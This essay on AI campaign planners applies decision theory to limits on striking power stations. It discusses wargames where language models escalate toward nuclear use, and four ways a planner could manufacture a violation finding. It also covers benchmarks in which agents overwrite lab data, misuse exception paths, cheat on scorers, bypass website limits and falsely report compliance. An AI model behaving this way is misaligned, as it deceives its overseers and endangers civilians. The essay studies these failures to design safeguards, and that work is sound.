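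The problem persists in newer models. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, summarise a 2025 study of twelve models newer than those Rivera and colleagues tested. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk of catastrophic acts, and some models struck against orders. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal test on a personal blog, let Claude Sonnet 5.5 choose whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of its own side's civilians, when doing so would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. It struck in none of 32 runs when those civilians were American, in 13 when they were French and in 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. Choices also varied by country in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, where models chose a nuclear threat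 or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States, although some of that gap may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

Nobody has a good explanation for these tendencies. League and Dawson (2026) make this their main point in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, after running their own wargame between AI players. Without an explanation, a designer cannot use one model's record to predict how its successor will behave.

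### Settings, prompts and Japanese

Small changes may also make a model less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran a version of the wargame by Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral-7B, in charge of eight nations over 14 simulated days. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0, which reduces the role of chance in the model's choice of words, cut the average escalation score by 48%. Adding a reflection prompt, which told the model to write down privately how it might de-escalate before it acted, cut the score by 57%. Each change reduced violent escalation by over 80%.

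Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence is thin for such a broad claim. They tested one model with ten runs per remedy, from a peaceful starting point, and did not measure whether the calmer nations still achieved their aims. On the last day, escalation was still well above its starting level, at about 60% of the score without a remedy. The temperature result needs particular care because a low temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is restrained. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

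Changing the language of a simulation can make a model less likely to recommend a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country in the last round of a crisis. The country had nuclear weapons, its opponent had none, and a launch would win the game without any risk of retaliation. When the country was already far ahead and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When neither side was ahead, the rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese. When the country was about to lose, the language made little difference, and the two rates were 90% and 97%.

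Touchent varied the languages of the prompt and the reasoning separately to find the cause, using the scenario where a launch was unnecessary. The table shows Sonnet's launch rates, with 30 runs per cell.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language the model reasoned in had a much larger effect. In Japanese, the model brought up the moral cost and the millions of lives, which the prompt never mentioned. Touchent suggests that Japanese text reflects more of the memory of the atomic bombings, but could not inspect the training data to check. Changing the language does not reliably prevent launches. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language, and Gemini Pro 3.1, which launched less often in Japanese, launched in 53% of runs in English and 100% in French.

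With the same English prompt and no instruction about reasoning, Sonnet launched in 40% of runs. Adding a sentence that required it to write out all its analysis in English raised that to 93%, the figure in the table's top left cell. This increase deserves more attention than the Japanese result. An engineer could add such a sentence for a good reason, such as giving supervisors a record to check, and more than double the rate of unnecessary nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter's prompt also asked for written reflection, but specifically about de-escalation, so telling a planner to think more carefully is not a safeguard in itself.

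### What follows for the design of a planner

A language model's disposition is too unstable to serve as the constraint. The limit on power stations should sit in a separate program whose state the model cannot change. Calming prompts and a low temperature are worth adding because they take almost no effort, but the limit has to hold when they fail. The return to restraint should also be automatic. Payne's models could de-escalate, but none did so reliably, so a rule that waits for the planner to propose peace may delay that return for a long time.

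A planner's response to provocation depends on its prompt, temperature, working language and model version, so it should be retested whenever any of these changes. Retesting each time is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's aim of fielding new models within 30 days of release. The tests should include deadlines and name the real countries involved, and the planner should not be told that it is being tested. Each case should be run many times. In service, a planner could also answer the same question several times, and if its answers disagree about retaliation, that is a reason to call in a person.

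Rules for handling accidents have to come from outside the model. The planner's log should label each hostile act as deliberate, accidental or unknown, with unknown as the default until the detector reports. People should decide whether to tell the enemy about an accident on their own side, since no model in Payne's games did so unprompted.

Simulated crises remain useful for finding failures. In *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) argues that militaries should use open-ended wargames to stress-test language models, but that no such game should inform planning without a safety case, which is an auditable, evidence-based argument that the system is safe for its intended use. On that view, designers must fix a planner that retaliates against a false report in a wargame, but they can't conclude that a planner is safe because it held back in one.

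## The planner's incentive to find violations

In the simulated crises, each model was given a finished record of its rival's actions. A deployed campaign planner may help create that record, because it reads incident reports, requests reconnaissance and proposes operations that the enemy will react to. It therefore has some influence over whether the detector records a violation, and a recorded violation usually lets it offer better plans.

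### What a finding is worth to the planner

Suppose a program scores each plan by how far it advances the commander's aims. As an illustration, say the best plan scores 60 when power stations are off limits and 80 when they can be targeted. If the score ignores the enemy's response, releasing the constraint can never lower the best score, because every plan that was allowed before is still allowed. A violation finding that releases the constraint is worth 20 points here, so an operation that raises the chance of a finding from 5% to 15% adds 2 points to the expected score. The planner will choose that operation over one that is 1 point better on its military merits.

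Counting the enemy's likely retaliation would narrow the gap and might reverse it. This is worth doing, but the incentive would then depend on forecasts of the enemy's reaction, which are often wrong.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) illustrate the same problem in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* with a robot at a concert venue. At the entrance, the robot gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar and serves anyone who has a wristband. Staff check 1% of customers and penalise the robot for mistakes. If its score covers only the entrance, it gives wristbands to people who look old enough, and if the score covers only the bar, it serves only people with wristbands. When the designers add the two scores together, it gives everyone a wristband, because each one is a future sale. This earns it an expected 0.99 points per customer, against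 about 0.50 for sorting people by how old they look.

Designers can look for this kind of incentive before they build the system. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams of how variables affect each other to identify which ones a system could gain by controlling. Under the test in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), such an incentive exists when a path of arrows runs from the system's choice, through the variable, to its score. For a campaign planner, the path runs from its choice of action to the violation finding, and from the finding to the score of its plans. A designer can try to remove the incentive by cutting either arrow.

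This can happen without the planner deceiving anyone. A program that compares thousands of plans keeps the one with the highest score, whatever made the score high. A language model can learn to do the same if its training rewarded strong plans. Officers choosing between two versions of a planner may also prefer the one with stronger plans, without noticing that it finds more violations.

### Four routes to a release

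A planner can search selectively. Imagine a week with 50 fires, outages and explosions near power stations, all of them innocent, each with a 2% chance of looking like an enemy attack. If the detector examines one incident chosen in advance, the chance of a false finding is 2%. If the planner goes through all 50, the chance that at least one looks like a violation is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

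With 35 incidents the chance is about even, and with 100 it is 87%. The calculation treats the incidents as independent. If one faulty sensor produces many of the false signs, they will arrive in clusters, and weeks with no false sign will be more common.

Searching also makes weak evidence look strong. Suppose a real violation looks like one 90% of the time. For a single incident chosen in advance, a positive result multiplies the odds of a real violation by 45 (0.90 divided by the false-positive rate of 0.02). After a search of 50 incidents, finding at least one that looks like a violation multiplies the odds that one of them was real by only about 1.5, because the search would probably have found an apparent violation even if none were real. A commander who sees the one suspicious fire and never hears about the other 49 incidents will greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

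The planner can run a similar search on a single fire by repeatedly asking a language model about it. The answers often differ, as they did in the nuclear benchmark, so repeated questions become a loophole if the planner can stop at the first "yes".

A planner can also find violations by reading ambiguous evidence in one direction. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial. Only 30 of the 55 patients qualified. The other 25 had a lab result of 10.5, just over the limit of 10.0. Without any evidence, one model, Minimax-M2.7, decided that these results might be "data entry errors" and overwrote them with values that qualified. A planner can get a similar result without changing any data, by accepting "possibly a drone" as sufficient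 when a report points towards a violation and asking for more proof when a report points away from one.

The planner can also stretch the definition of a violation. If the enemy hits a diesel generator behind a barracks, the planner may classify the generator as a power station because it produces power. When the planner chooses its own targets, it benefits from a narrow definition of "power station" that leaves substations and pipelines open to attack. Designers can make this harder by requiring one definition for both purposes, so that if a generator counts when the enemy hits it, the planner must spare the enemy's generators too.

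Finally, the planner can provoke the enemy into a violation. It might suggest placing an air-defence battery next to its own side's power station, which is easy to justify on military grounds. The enemy may then hit the station when it attacks the battery. Unlike the other routes, provocation can produce a real violation, which even a perfectly accurate detector would confirm.

### What AI agents do when a rule blocks their goal

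No public test has yet measured whether a planner with a conditional constraint takes any of these routes. The closest evidence comes from office work, programming and cybersecurity done by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on 97 scenarios set in seven invented organisations, for 13,968 runs in all. In a typical task, an agent has to release a batch of payments, one of which still lacks a signature. It cannot finish the job without breaking a rule, and nobody is available to approve an exception. Half of the runs that had a rule also included what the paper calls persistence, meaning that the prompt told the agent not to stop until the task was done, and an automated message sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The table shows how often agents broke the rule.

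| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents usually knew the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In a smaller sample, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it in 89% of cases. Agents most often broke a rule by using an exception path, an emergency option with written conditions that the situation did not meet. One agent noted that the option was for re-sending payments a bank had returned, then used it to send a payment that was missing a signature. Release from a conditional constraint is also an exception with a written condition, so this is the closest published parallel to a planner stretching the definition of a violation.

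Where the rule appeared mattered more than persistence did. A commander's limit on power stations should therefore be in the planner's direct instructions, not only in an annex it has to look up. Even so, agents with persistence broke rules in the user's own instruction in one run out of twelve.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 40 scenarios, each with a performance target that conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. The share of runs with deliberate misconduct ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most models reached at least 25%. In a separate session, the models judged their own misconduct and called it unethical in 61% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Many models that committed violations while pursuing a target could therefore recognise them when they had no target to meet.

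Newer models can do much better. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI safety company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) put the highest rate at 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary, as when an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. The range shows that giving an AI system a goal doesn't inevitably lead it to cheat. But even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent given 100 tasks would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once, if the risk were independent for each task.

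Telling agents not to cheat helps only partly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models cybersecurity tasks with and without such instructions, and the strictest version cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. According to the news site CyberScoop, the models in that study did not acknowledge that they were cheating, and fewer than half said it was wrong when a user challenged them. These results are less encouraging than the self-judgments in the study by Li and colleagues, perhaps because a challenged model is defending its own work, while a model in a separate session is grading a transcript.

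Similar behaviour occurs outside closed test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around restrictions on data and its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

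An earlier assessment, from September, covered more serious cybersecurity incidents and is more directly relevant to how a model treats unwelcome evidence. Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. In some of the incidents, though, the models had tried to stop the task, and none pursued anything beyond its assigned exercise.

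These reports describe individual cases and don't show how often such cases occur. The same is true of *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue of 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception, so a designer shouldn't assume that a planner that stretches a rule will report it.

### How far the evidence applies to military planning

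The rates above are weak evidence of how often a campaign planner would misbehave. Lee and colleagues designed every scenario so that the agent had to choose between the rule and the goal, and they removed everyone who could have granted permission, whereas a headquarters has people on duty. The agents in these tests also broke rules directly, by paying money or changing records. If a separate program controls the limit on power stations, a planner cannot lift the limit directly and can only influence the finding of a violation.

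Results also change with small differences in an agent's role. In two nearly identical scenarios, Li and colleagues asked agents to check whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and then write a report. Misconduct occurred in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. Nobody can tell in advance which scenario a military planner would resemble.

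*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a warning that models which cheat when little is at stake will cause more trouble when the stakes are high. This is plausible, but the tests described here did not compare low and high stakes. Lee and colleagues found that pressure to complete a task increased rule-breaking for almost every model and rule position they tested, so this finding is the most likely to carry over to campaign planners. A campaign planner will be under that pressure by design. Its evidence will also be much less clear than a lab result or a missing signature, which makes biased readings easier to produce and harder to spot.

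### Giving the finding to someone else

The most direct remedy is to prevent the planner's choices from influencing the violation finding. The detector is then separate from the planner, and its designers score it only on the accuracy of its findings, not on the plans that a release makes possible. Ideally, it has no information about which targets a release would open. The planner cannot choose which incidents the detector examines or send it arguments about them.

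The example of the robot at the concert supports this arrangement, because the robot did each job correctly when its score covered only that job. The gap between how models acted under pressure and how they judged their own conduct also supports it. A language model may therefore be better at detecting violations than at planning, provided that it gains nothing from finding one.

Separating the detector from the planner is difficult. If the planner directs the drones, it decides which fires they photograph, and the detector sees only the evidence the planner chose to collect. The detector therefore needs its own power to request evidence. If both systems run on the same model, they may misread the same image in the same way. And if a commander who wants the power stations destroyed controls both systems, that commander may try to influence the detector's findings directly, which a rule about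 software would not prevent.

Bad findings can also spread among planners. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that shared records of their work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If campaign planners behave the same way, they could learn what to try next from another planner's rejected violation finding. The detector and human supervisors should keep such findings on file, but the planners should not see them.

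A separate detector does not protect against provocation. If the planner's proposal provokes a real enemy strike on a power station, the detector will correctly report the strike. Preventing provocation requires changing how the planner's proposals are scored.

### Making the planner indifferent to release

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe several ways to stop a system from gaining from a change in its rules. One is a corrective reward, which cancels the gain at the moment of the change. In the example above, the correction would be 60 − 80 = −20. A planner that reaches a release can use a plan worth 80 but loses 20 points, so it ends up with 60, the same as if the limit had stayed. The correction does not distort its later planning, because taking 20 points from every plan does not change their ranking.

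Another method, the policy counterfactual, evaluates the condition as if the system had followed a default policy. For the robot, the question "does this customer have a wristband?" becomes "would this customer have a wristband if the robot always checked ID?", so it can no longer raise its score by handing out wristbands. For a planner, the default might be to leave air defences where they are and follow a fixed list of checks. A strike that occurred only because the planner moved a battery next to the power station would then not raise its score, because the strike would not have happened under the default policy.

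Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives, which generalise several ideas of this kind. The designer marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning hard to define a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. The system then scores each action as if the action had no effect on that part. In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person standing next to a river blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to earn the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates every route as if the person will stay there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

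This is close to what a designer would want from a campaign planner. The planner would choose among operations as if power stations would stay off limits, and would use a release only if one came about anyway. The practical drawback is that it would not prepare for a release. Commanders normally want contingency plans, so somebody else would have to draw them up.

All these methods depend on estimates that are hard to make in war. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the system knows the true model of its world. If the planner really gains 30 points from a release and the designer subtracts 20, the planner still gains 10. If the designer subtracts 40, the planner loses 10 points from a release and has a reason to overlook real violations. To use the policy counterfactual, someone must judge whether the enemy would have attacked under a different deployment, which intelligence officers may dispute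 for years. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that a corrective reward "isn't stable", because the system would lose nothing by deleting it.

Farquhar and colleagues also point out that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if its ordinary behaviour is unlikely to cause harm by accident. In a simulated recommendation system, their method slowed unwanted changes in users' preferences but did not stop them, and even random recommendations caused some change. A war near power stations is at least as unstable, since routine flights and deployments can unintentionally provoke an enemy. An indifferent planner also has no reason to prevent a false release, so it has no reason to mention evidence that would clear the enemy.

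Both papers deal with systems that have an explicit numerical reward. Engineers can apply these methods to a program that searches through scored plans, or to the reward used in training. A language model that drafts plans from written instructions has no numerical reward for engineers to correct while it works. They can instruct it to be indifferent, but agents often break instructions.

### Fixing the search in advance

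A simpler remedy for selective search is for the designer to fix the detector's search rules before the war, or at least before an incident, and to prevent the planner from adding to them. The rules cover which kinds of incident the detector will examine, which sources it will consult, how many times it may query a model about the same evidence, and when it must stop.

The detector must then correct for the number of incidents it examines. To keep the overall chance of a false finding at about 2% across 50 incidents, it must use a standard that an innocent incident would meet only 0.04% of the time (2% divided by 50). Under a standard bell-curve model of the evidence, a test that catches 90% of real violations at the 2% level would catch only about half at 0.04%. With only five incidents, the standard would be 0.4%, and the detector would catch about three quarters of the real violations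 among them. How much evidence a finding should need before this correction is a separate choice.

If an adversary knows which incidents are on a short list, it can attack somewhere the list doesn't cover. If the list is long and open-ended, the adversary can start dozens of harmless fires to raise the standard of proof, then hide a real strike among them. A designer can limit the second problem by giving the most important power stations their own fixed allowance for false findings, which incidents elsewhere do not use up.

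The detector should also record evidence against a violation, including incidents that turned out to be innocent, "no" answers from the model, and other explanations for the incident under review. This evidence can completely change a conclusion. With the error rates used above, the chance that exactly one of a week's 50 incidents looks like a violation is about 37%, whether one of them was a real violation or none was. A commander with the full record would therefore learn nothing from that one suspicious incident about whether a violation had occurred.

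A program should create the record automatically, because an agent's own account may be wrong. In the sample of violations that Lee and colleagues examined, 60 of 178 final reports falsely stated that the agent had complied with the rule. Even an automatic record can contain only what somebody looked for. If a planner never requests the maintenance log of a burnt transformer, for example, the record will contain no evidence that the fire was an accident. The fixed search plan should therefore list the checks that could clear the enemy as well as those that could incriminate it.

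### Human staffs have the same incentive

This problem predates machines, as Jodl's proposal of 1940 shows. A staff officer who wants to bomb power stations can also search selectively for violations, stretch a definition or suggest a provocative deployment. If the people who detect violations are just as biased as an AI system, replacing them with one may not make false releases more common.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues put human staff through their scenarios, so their results cannot show whether people would have done better. The most important clear difference is that a machine can examine more incidents. A human staff might look closely at 50 in a week, while an AI system could look at 1,000. Even if the AI system's false-alarm rate were twenty times lower, at 0.1%, the chance of at least one false sign would again be about 63%, because the larger search would offset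 the gain in accuracy.

Copies of a model are also less useful than people as second opinions, because they tend to make the same mistake and their agreement may look like confirmation. Two officers may have different training, rivalries and doubts, so one of them may object. An officer who invents a pretext can also face a court martial, although the history of reprisals suggests that this seldom deters anyone whose superiors want the pretext.

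In other respects the machine is easier to control than a human officer. Engineers can log everything it examined and hide from it what a release would unlock, which nobody can do with an officer who has read the war plan. They can also give a detector the same evidence twice, once when a finding would open new targets and once when it would open none. If it finds more violations in the first case, the difference directly measures its bias. Like the tests of the planner itself, this test has to look like ordinary work.

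## Evidence thresholds for releasing a limit

Evidence of a violation will rarely be conclusive in war, even if the detector has no incentive to find one. Designers therefore need an evidence threshold, which is the probability of a violation that the detector must reach before the limit lifts. They can derive it from the harm of lifting the limit when no violation has occurred and the harm of keeping it when one has.

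### The threshold formula

Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that this enemy deliberately struck a power station. Let *F* be the cost of a false release, meaning how much worse it is to lift the limit than to keep it when there was no such violation. Let *M* be the cost of a missed violation, meaning how much worse it is to keep the limit than to lift it when the violation was real. Lifting the limit is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Keeping it has an expected cost of *pM*. A release is the better choice when

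*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The threshold is 50% if *F* equals *M*, 90% if *F* is nine times *M*, and 99% if *F* is 99 times *M*. Only the ratio matters, so a government has to say how many missed violations it would accept to avoid one false release, but it doesn't have to put an absolute value on a power station.

That ratio is easy to get wrong because a release can start a chain of reprisals, which affects both *F* and *M*. *F* should include the whole chain that a false release may start, which averages ten acts if each act has a 90% chance of drawing an answer. A justified release can also start a chain, and this lowers *M* because keeping the limit would have avoided it. If answering a real violation would do more harm than it prevents, *M* is negative and no amount of evidence justifies a release.

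*M* also shrinks if the detector can keep investigating, because a limit kept today can still be released next week, and the only harm may come from the delay. That harm is small after a single strike but large if the enemy is destroying a station every night.

A government should fix the ratio of *M* to *F* before a war, because an attack makes restraint look more harmful. If anger raises *M* from a ninth of *F* to equal *F*, the threshold falls from 90% to 50% without any new evidence.

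### From reports to a probability

The detector must also turn reports into a value of *p*, usually with Bayes' rule. The rule starts from a prior (the probability before any report arrives) and adjusts it according to how well the evidence distinguishes real violations from innocent incidents.

Suppose that 2% of the fires and explosions at power stations are deliberate enemy strikes, and that one kind of sensor flags 95% of the strikes and 5% of the other incidents. Out of 1,000 incidents, 20 are strikes, and the sensor flags 19 of them. It also flags 49 of the other 980. Only 19 of the 68 flagged incidents, or 28%, are strikes, even though the sensor is right 95% of the time.

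The first positive report multiplies the odds of a real strike by 19 (95 divided by 5). A second positive report multiplies them by 19 again only if its errors are independent of the first's.

| Positive reports | Independent of each other | All based on one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 88% | 28% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% |

With a threshold of 90%, two independent reports fall just short and three are enough. But all three sources will flag only 86% of real strikes, so requiring three reports means missing the other 14%.

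These probabilities are sensitive to their inputs. If the sensor's false-alarm rate is 20% instead of 5%, three independent reports give a probability of 69% instead of 99%. A military that measures the rate in peacetime exercises, when nobody is trying to fool the sensor, could easily underestimate it by that much. The prior matters as much, because if the detector starts from 10% instead of 2%, two reports raise the probability to 98%, past the threshold. An adversary could therefore make a release more likely without altering the evidence about any incident, for example by leaking a forged order to attack the grid.

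*p* is also easy to overestimate, because a violation finding asserts that a strike took place, that it was deliberate and that this enemy carried it out. If the detector assigns 95% probability to each claim, given the ones before it, *p* is only about 86% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Staff who checked each claim separately against a 90% standard would approve a release that does not meet the formula's threshold.

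### Reports that share a source

The right-hand column of the table describes three agencies that all watched the same drone video. If the video is misleading, it misleads all of them, and their agreement adds nothing to what the first one reported.

Even a small chance of a shared error can greatly weaken the evidence from agreeing sensors. Suppose the three reports come from different sensors, each still with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but in 1% of innocent incidents a common cause fools every sensor at once. Three positive reports then give a probability of 63% instead of 99%. Adding more sensors can't raise it above 67%, because the common cause would fool them too. Reaching 90% requires evidence that this cause could not have affected.

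An incident in spring 2026 shows how one weak source can pass for solid intelligence. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the military had already launched aircraft, and two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials then examined the underlying intelligence more closely and stopped the operation.

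The error came from a chatbot that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. This step added no evidence about the cargo, but Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product.

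The operation was not a reprisal, because nobody had accused China of breaking a limit, and it involved no conditional constraint. The account also rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war", which outsiders can't check. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds only that US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, had not immediately commented either.

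If the account is accurate, a numerical threshold alone would not have prevented the scare, because officers who took the report for ordinary finished intelligence would have given it a high probability. The safeguard that eventually worked was going back to the raw material. A detector can do this routinely if each report lists its original sources and marks any step an AI system performed. It should then count original sources rather than reports. CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the US military and intelligence agencies, so a detector that draws on several of them could not assume that such lists exist.

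### Collecting evidence until there is enough

A fixed rule such as "three positive reports" wastes effort on plainly innocent incidents and ends the inquiry too early on some that are not. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a better procedure, the sequential test, during the Second World War, partly so that inspectors could judge batches of war materials with fewer tests. The investigator sets two boundaries in advance and updates the probability that the claim is true after every observation. They accept the claim if the probability is above the upper boundary, reject it if it is below the lower one, and otherwise collect another observation.

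This example uses the same sensor, with a prior of 2%, an upper boundary of 90% and a lower boundary of 0.2%. A negative report divides the odds by 19, so it cancels a positive one. The detector finds a violation once positive reports outnumber negative ones by three, and closes the case once negative reports outnumber positive ones by one. The table compares this rule with one that collects three reports and requires all of them to be positive.

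| | Three out of three | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| Real strikes found | 86% | 95% |
| Innocent incidents wrongly found to be strikes | 1 in 8,000 | about 1 in 7,200 |
| Average reports per innocent incident | 3 | 1.1 |
| Average reports per real strike | 3 | 3.1 |

The sequential test finds more of the real strikes with almost the same risk of a false finding, and it needs far fewer reports because it drops most innocent incidents after the first report. However, an enemy who can spoil one sensor may get a real strike dismissed at once. If the test closes a case only when negative reports outnumber positive ones by two, it finds 99.7% of real strikes and needs an average of 2.2 reports per innocent incident.

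The test also gives some protection against people who keep asking for one more report until they get the answer they want. To raise the probability of a real strike from 2% to 90%, the evidence must be 441 times as likely after a real strike as after an innocent incident. The chance that an innocent incident produces such evidence is at most 1 in 441, however long collection continues. This guarantee holds only if the calculation includes every report, so it would fail if a planner could search selectively and leave out negative reports.

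These figures assume independent reports, and a detector may run out of them. A burnt transformer provides limited evidence, and an enemy can jam sensors or shell the site to keep inspectors away. The rule therefore needs a deadline. If neither boundary has been reached by then, the limit on power stations should stay in force, because under the formula *p* is still below the threshold.

### Waiting to see whether the behaviour persists

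When no more evidence about an incident is available, the detector can monitor what the enemy does next. Au and Nau's tournament program, mentioned earlier because it waits after an unexpected move, does this systematically. It is called the Derived Belief Strategy and works in five steps.

1. Model the opponent. The program starts by assuming that the other player uses tit-for-tat. It keeps one rule for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and each rule predicts the other player's next move. When the player has responded to the same outcome in the same way several times running, the program treats that rule as firm.
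2. Notice a surprise. If a move breaks a firm rule, the program marks the rule as violated but does not discard it. The move may have been an accident.
3. Wait. The program counts further violations of that rule, and meanwhile chooses its own moves as if the rule still held. If the other player follows the rule again, the count returns to zero and the program puts the surprise down to noise.
4. Conclude that the opponent has changed. This happens when the count passes a limit, which was four in the most successful version.
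5. Update. The program learns a new set of rules from recent moves. It keeps the old ones as a stopgap until they stop working, so that its own behaviour does not change abruptly and upset the other player.

The program competed in the noisy category of a 2005 tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. There were 165 programs, each match lasted 200 rounds, and noise reversed 10% of moves. The program's best version finished third, averaging 408.0 points per match. The two programs above it averaged 433.8 and 414.1, and each had helper programs that deliberately fed it points. Tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388.2.

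Against opponents outside such teams, the best version of the Derived Belief Strategy reached mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds, compared with 33% for tit-for-tat. It also cooperated with a defecting opponent less often, in 15% of rounds compared with 20% for tit-for-tat. It could tolerate accidental defections and still detect when an opponent had really turned hostile.

This result deserves less weight for three reasons. Au and Nau entered nine versions of the strategy, most of which cooperated with one another. The tournament also contained only errors of execution, so no program recorded the other player's move incorrectly, as a detector does when it accepts a false report. Finally, the method works best when the opponent follows a steady pattern, and a government at war may not have one or may change it on purpose.

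Waiting does much more harm in war than in a tournament, where a player that holds back for one round too many loses a point or so. With a limit of four, the program needs at least five violations of a rule before it registers a change in the opponent's behaviour, and a country would lose power stations while it waited. Sequential testing has a clear advantage here because it can use several reports about a single strike. Au and Nau thought that statistical hypothesis testing would improve on their simple count. A designer could combine the two methods by using a sequential test for any serious strike and keeping the wait for minor incidents, such as a drone that damages a fence. In either case, the detector should already have a record of how the enemy has treated power stations, so that it can recognise a departure from that pattern.

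### Several possible attackers

The calculations so far assume that either this enemy struck or the incident was innocent, but real incidents often have several suspects. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this situation with cyberattacks in mind. In the model, one of several potential attackers may get a chance to strike. The defender then sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack occurred and who was behind it, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

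The signal can mislead the defender in different ways, and the paper has a real case for each:

- In a false alarm, the defender perceives an attack that did not happen. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to break into its voter database. The hackers were working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which had hired them to simulate a Russian intrusion.
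- In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack. While the Stuxnet worm was wrecking centrifuges at Natanz for more than a year, Iranian officials blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage.
- In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action in Iraq, intruders took sensitive data from US military networks. The trail led to Abu Dhabi and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it learned that the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

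The defender in the model follows the threshold formula. If mistaken retaliation carries a penalty of 1 and retaliation brings a benefit of *y* whoever the target is, the defender retaliates only when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − *y*. Setting *F* to 1 − *y* and *M* to *y* in the formula gives the same threshold.

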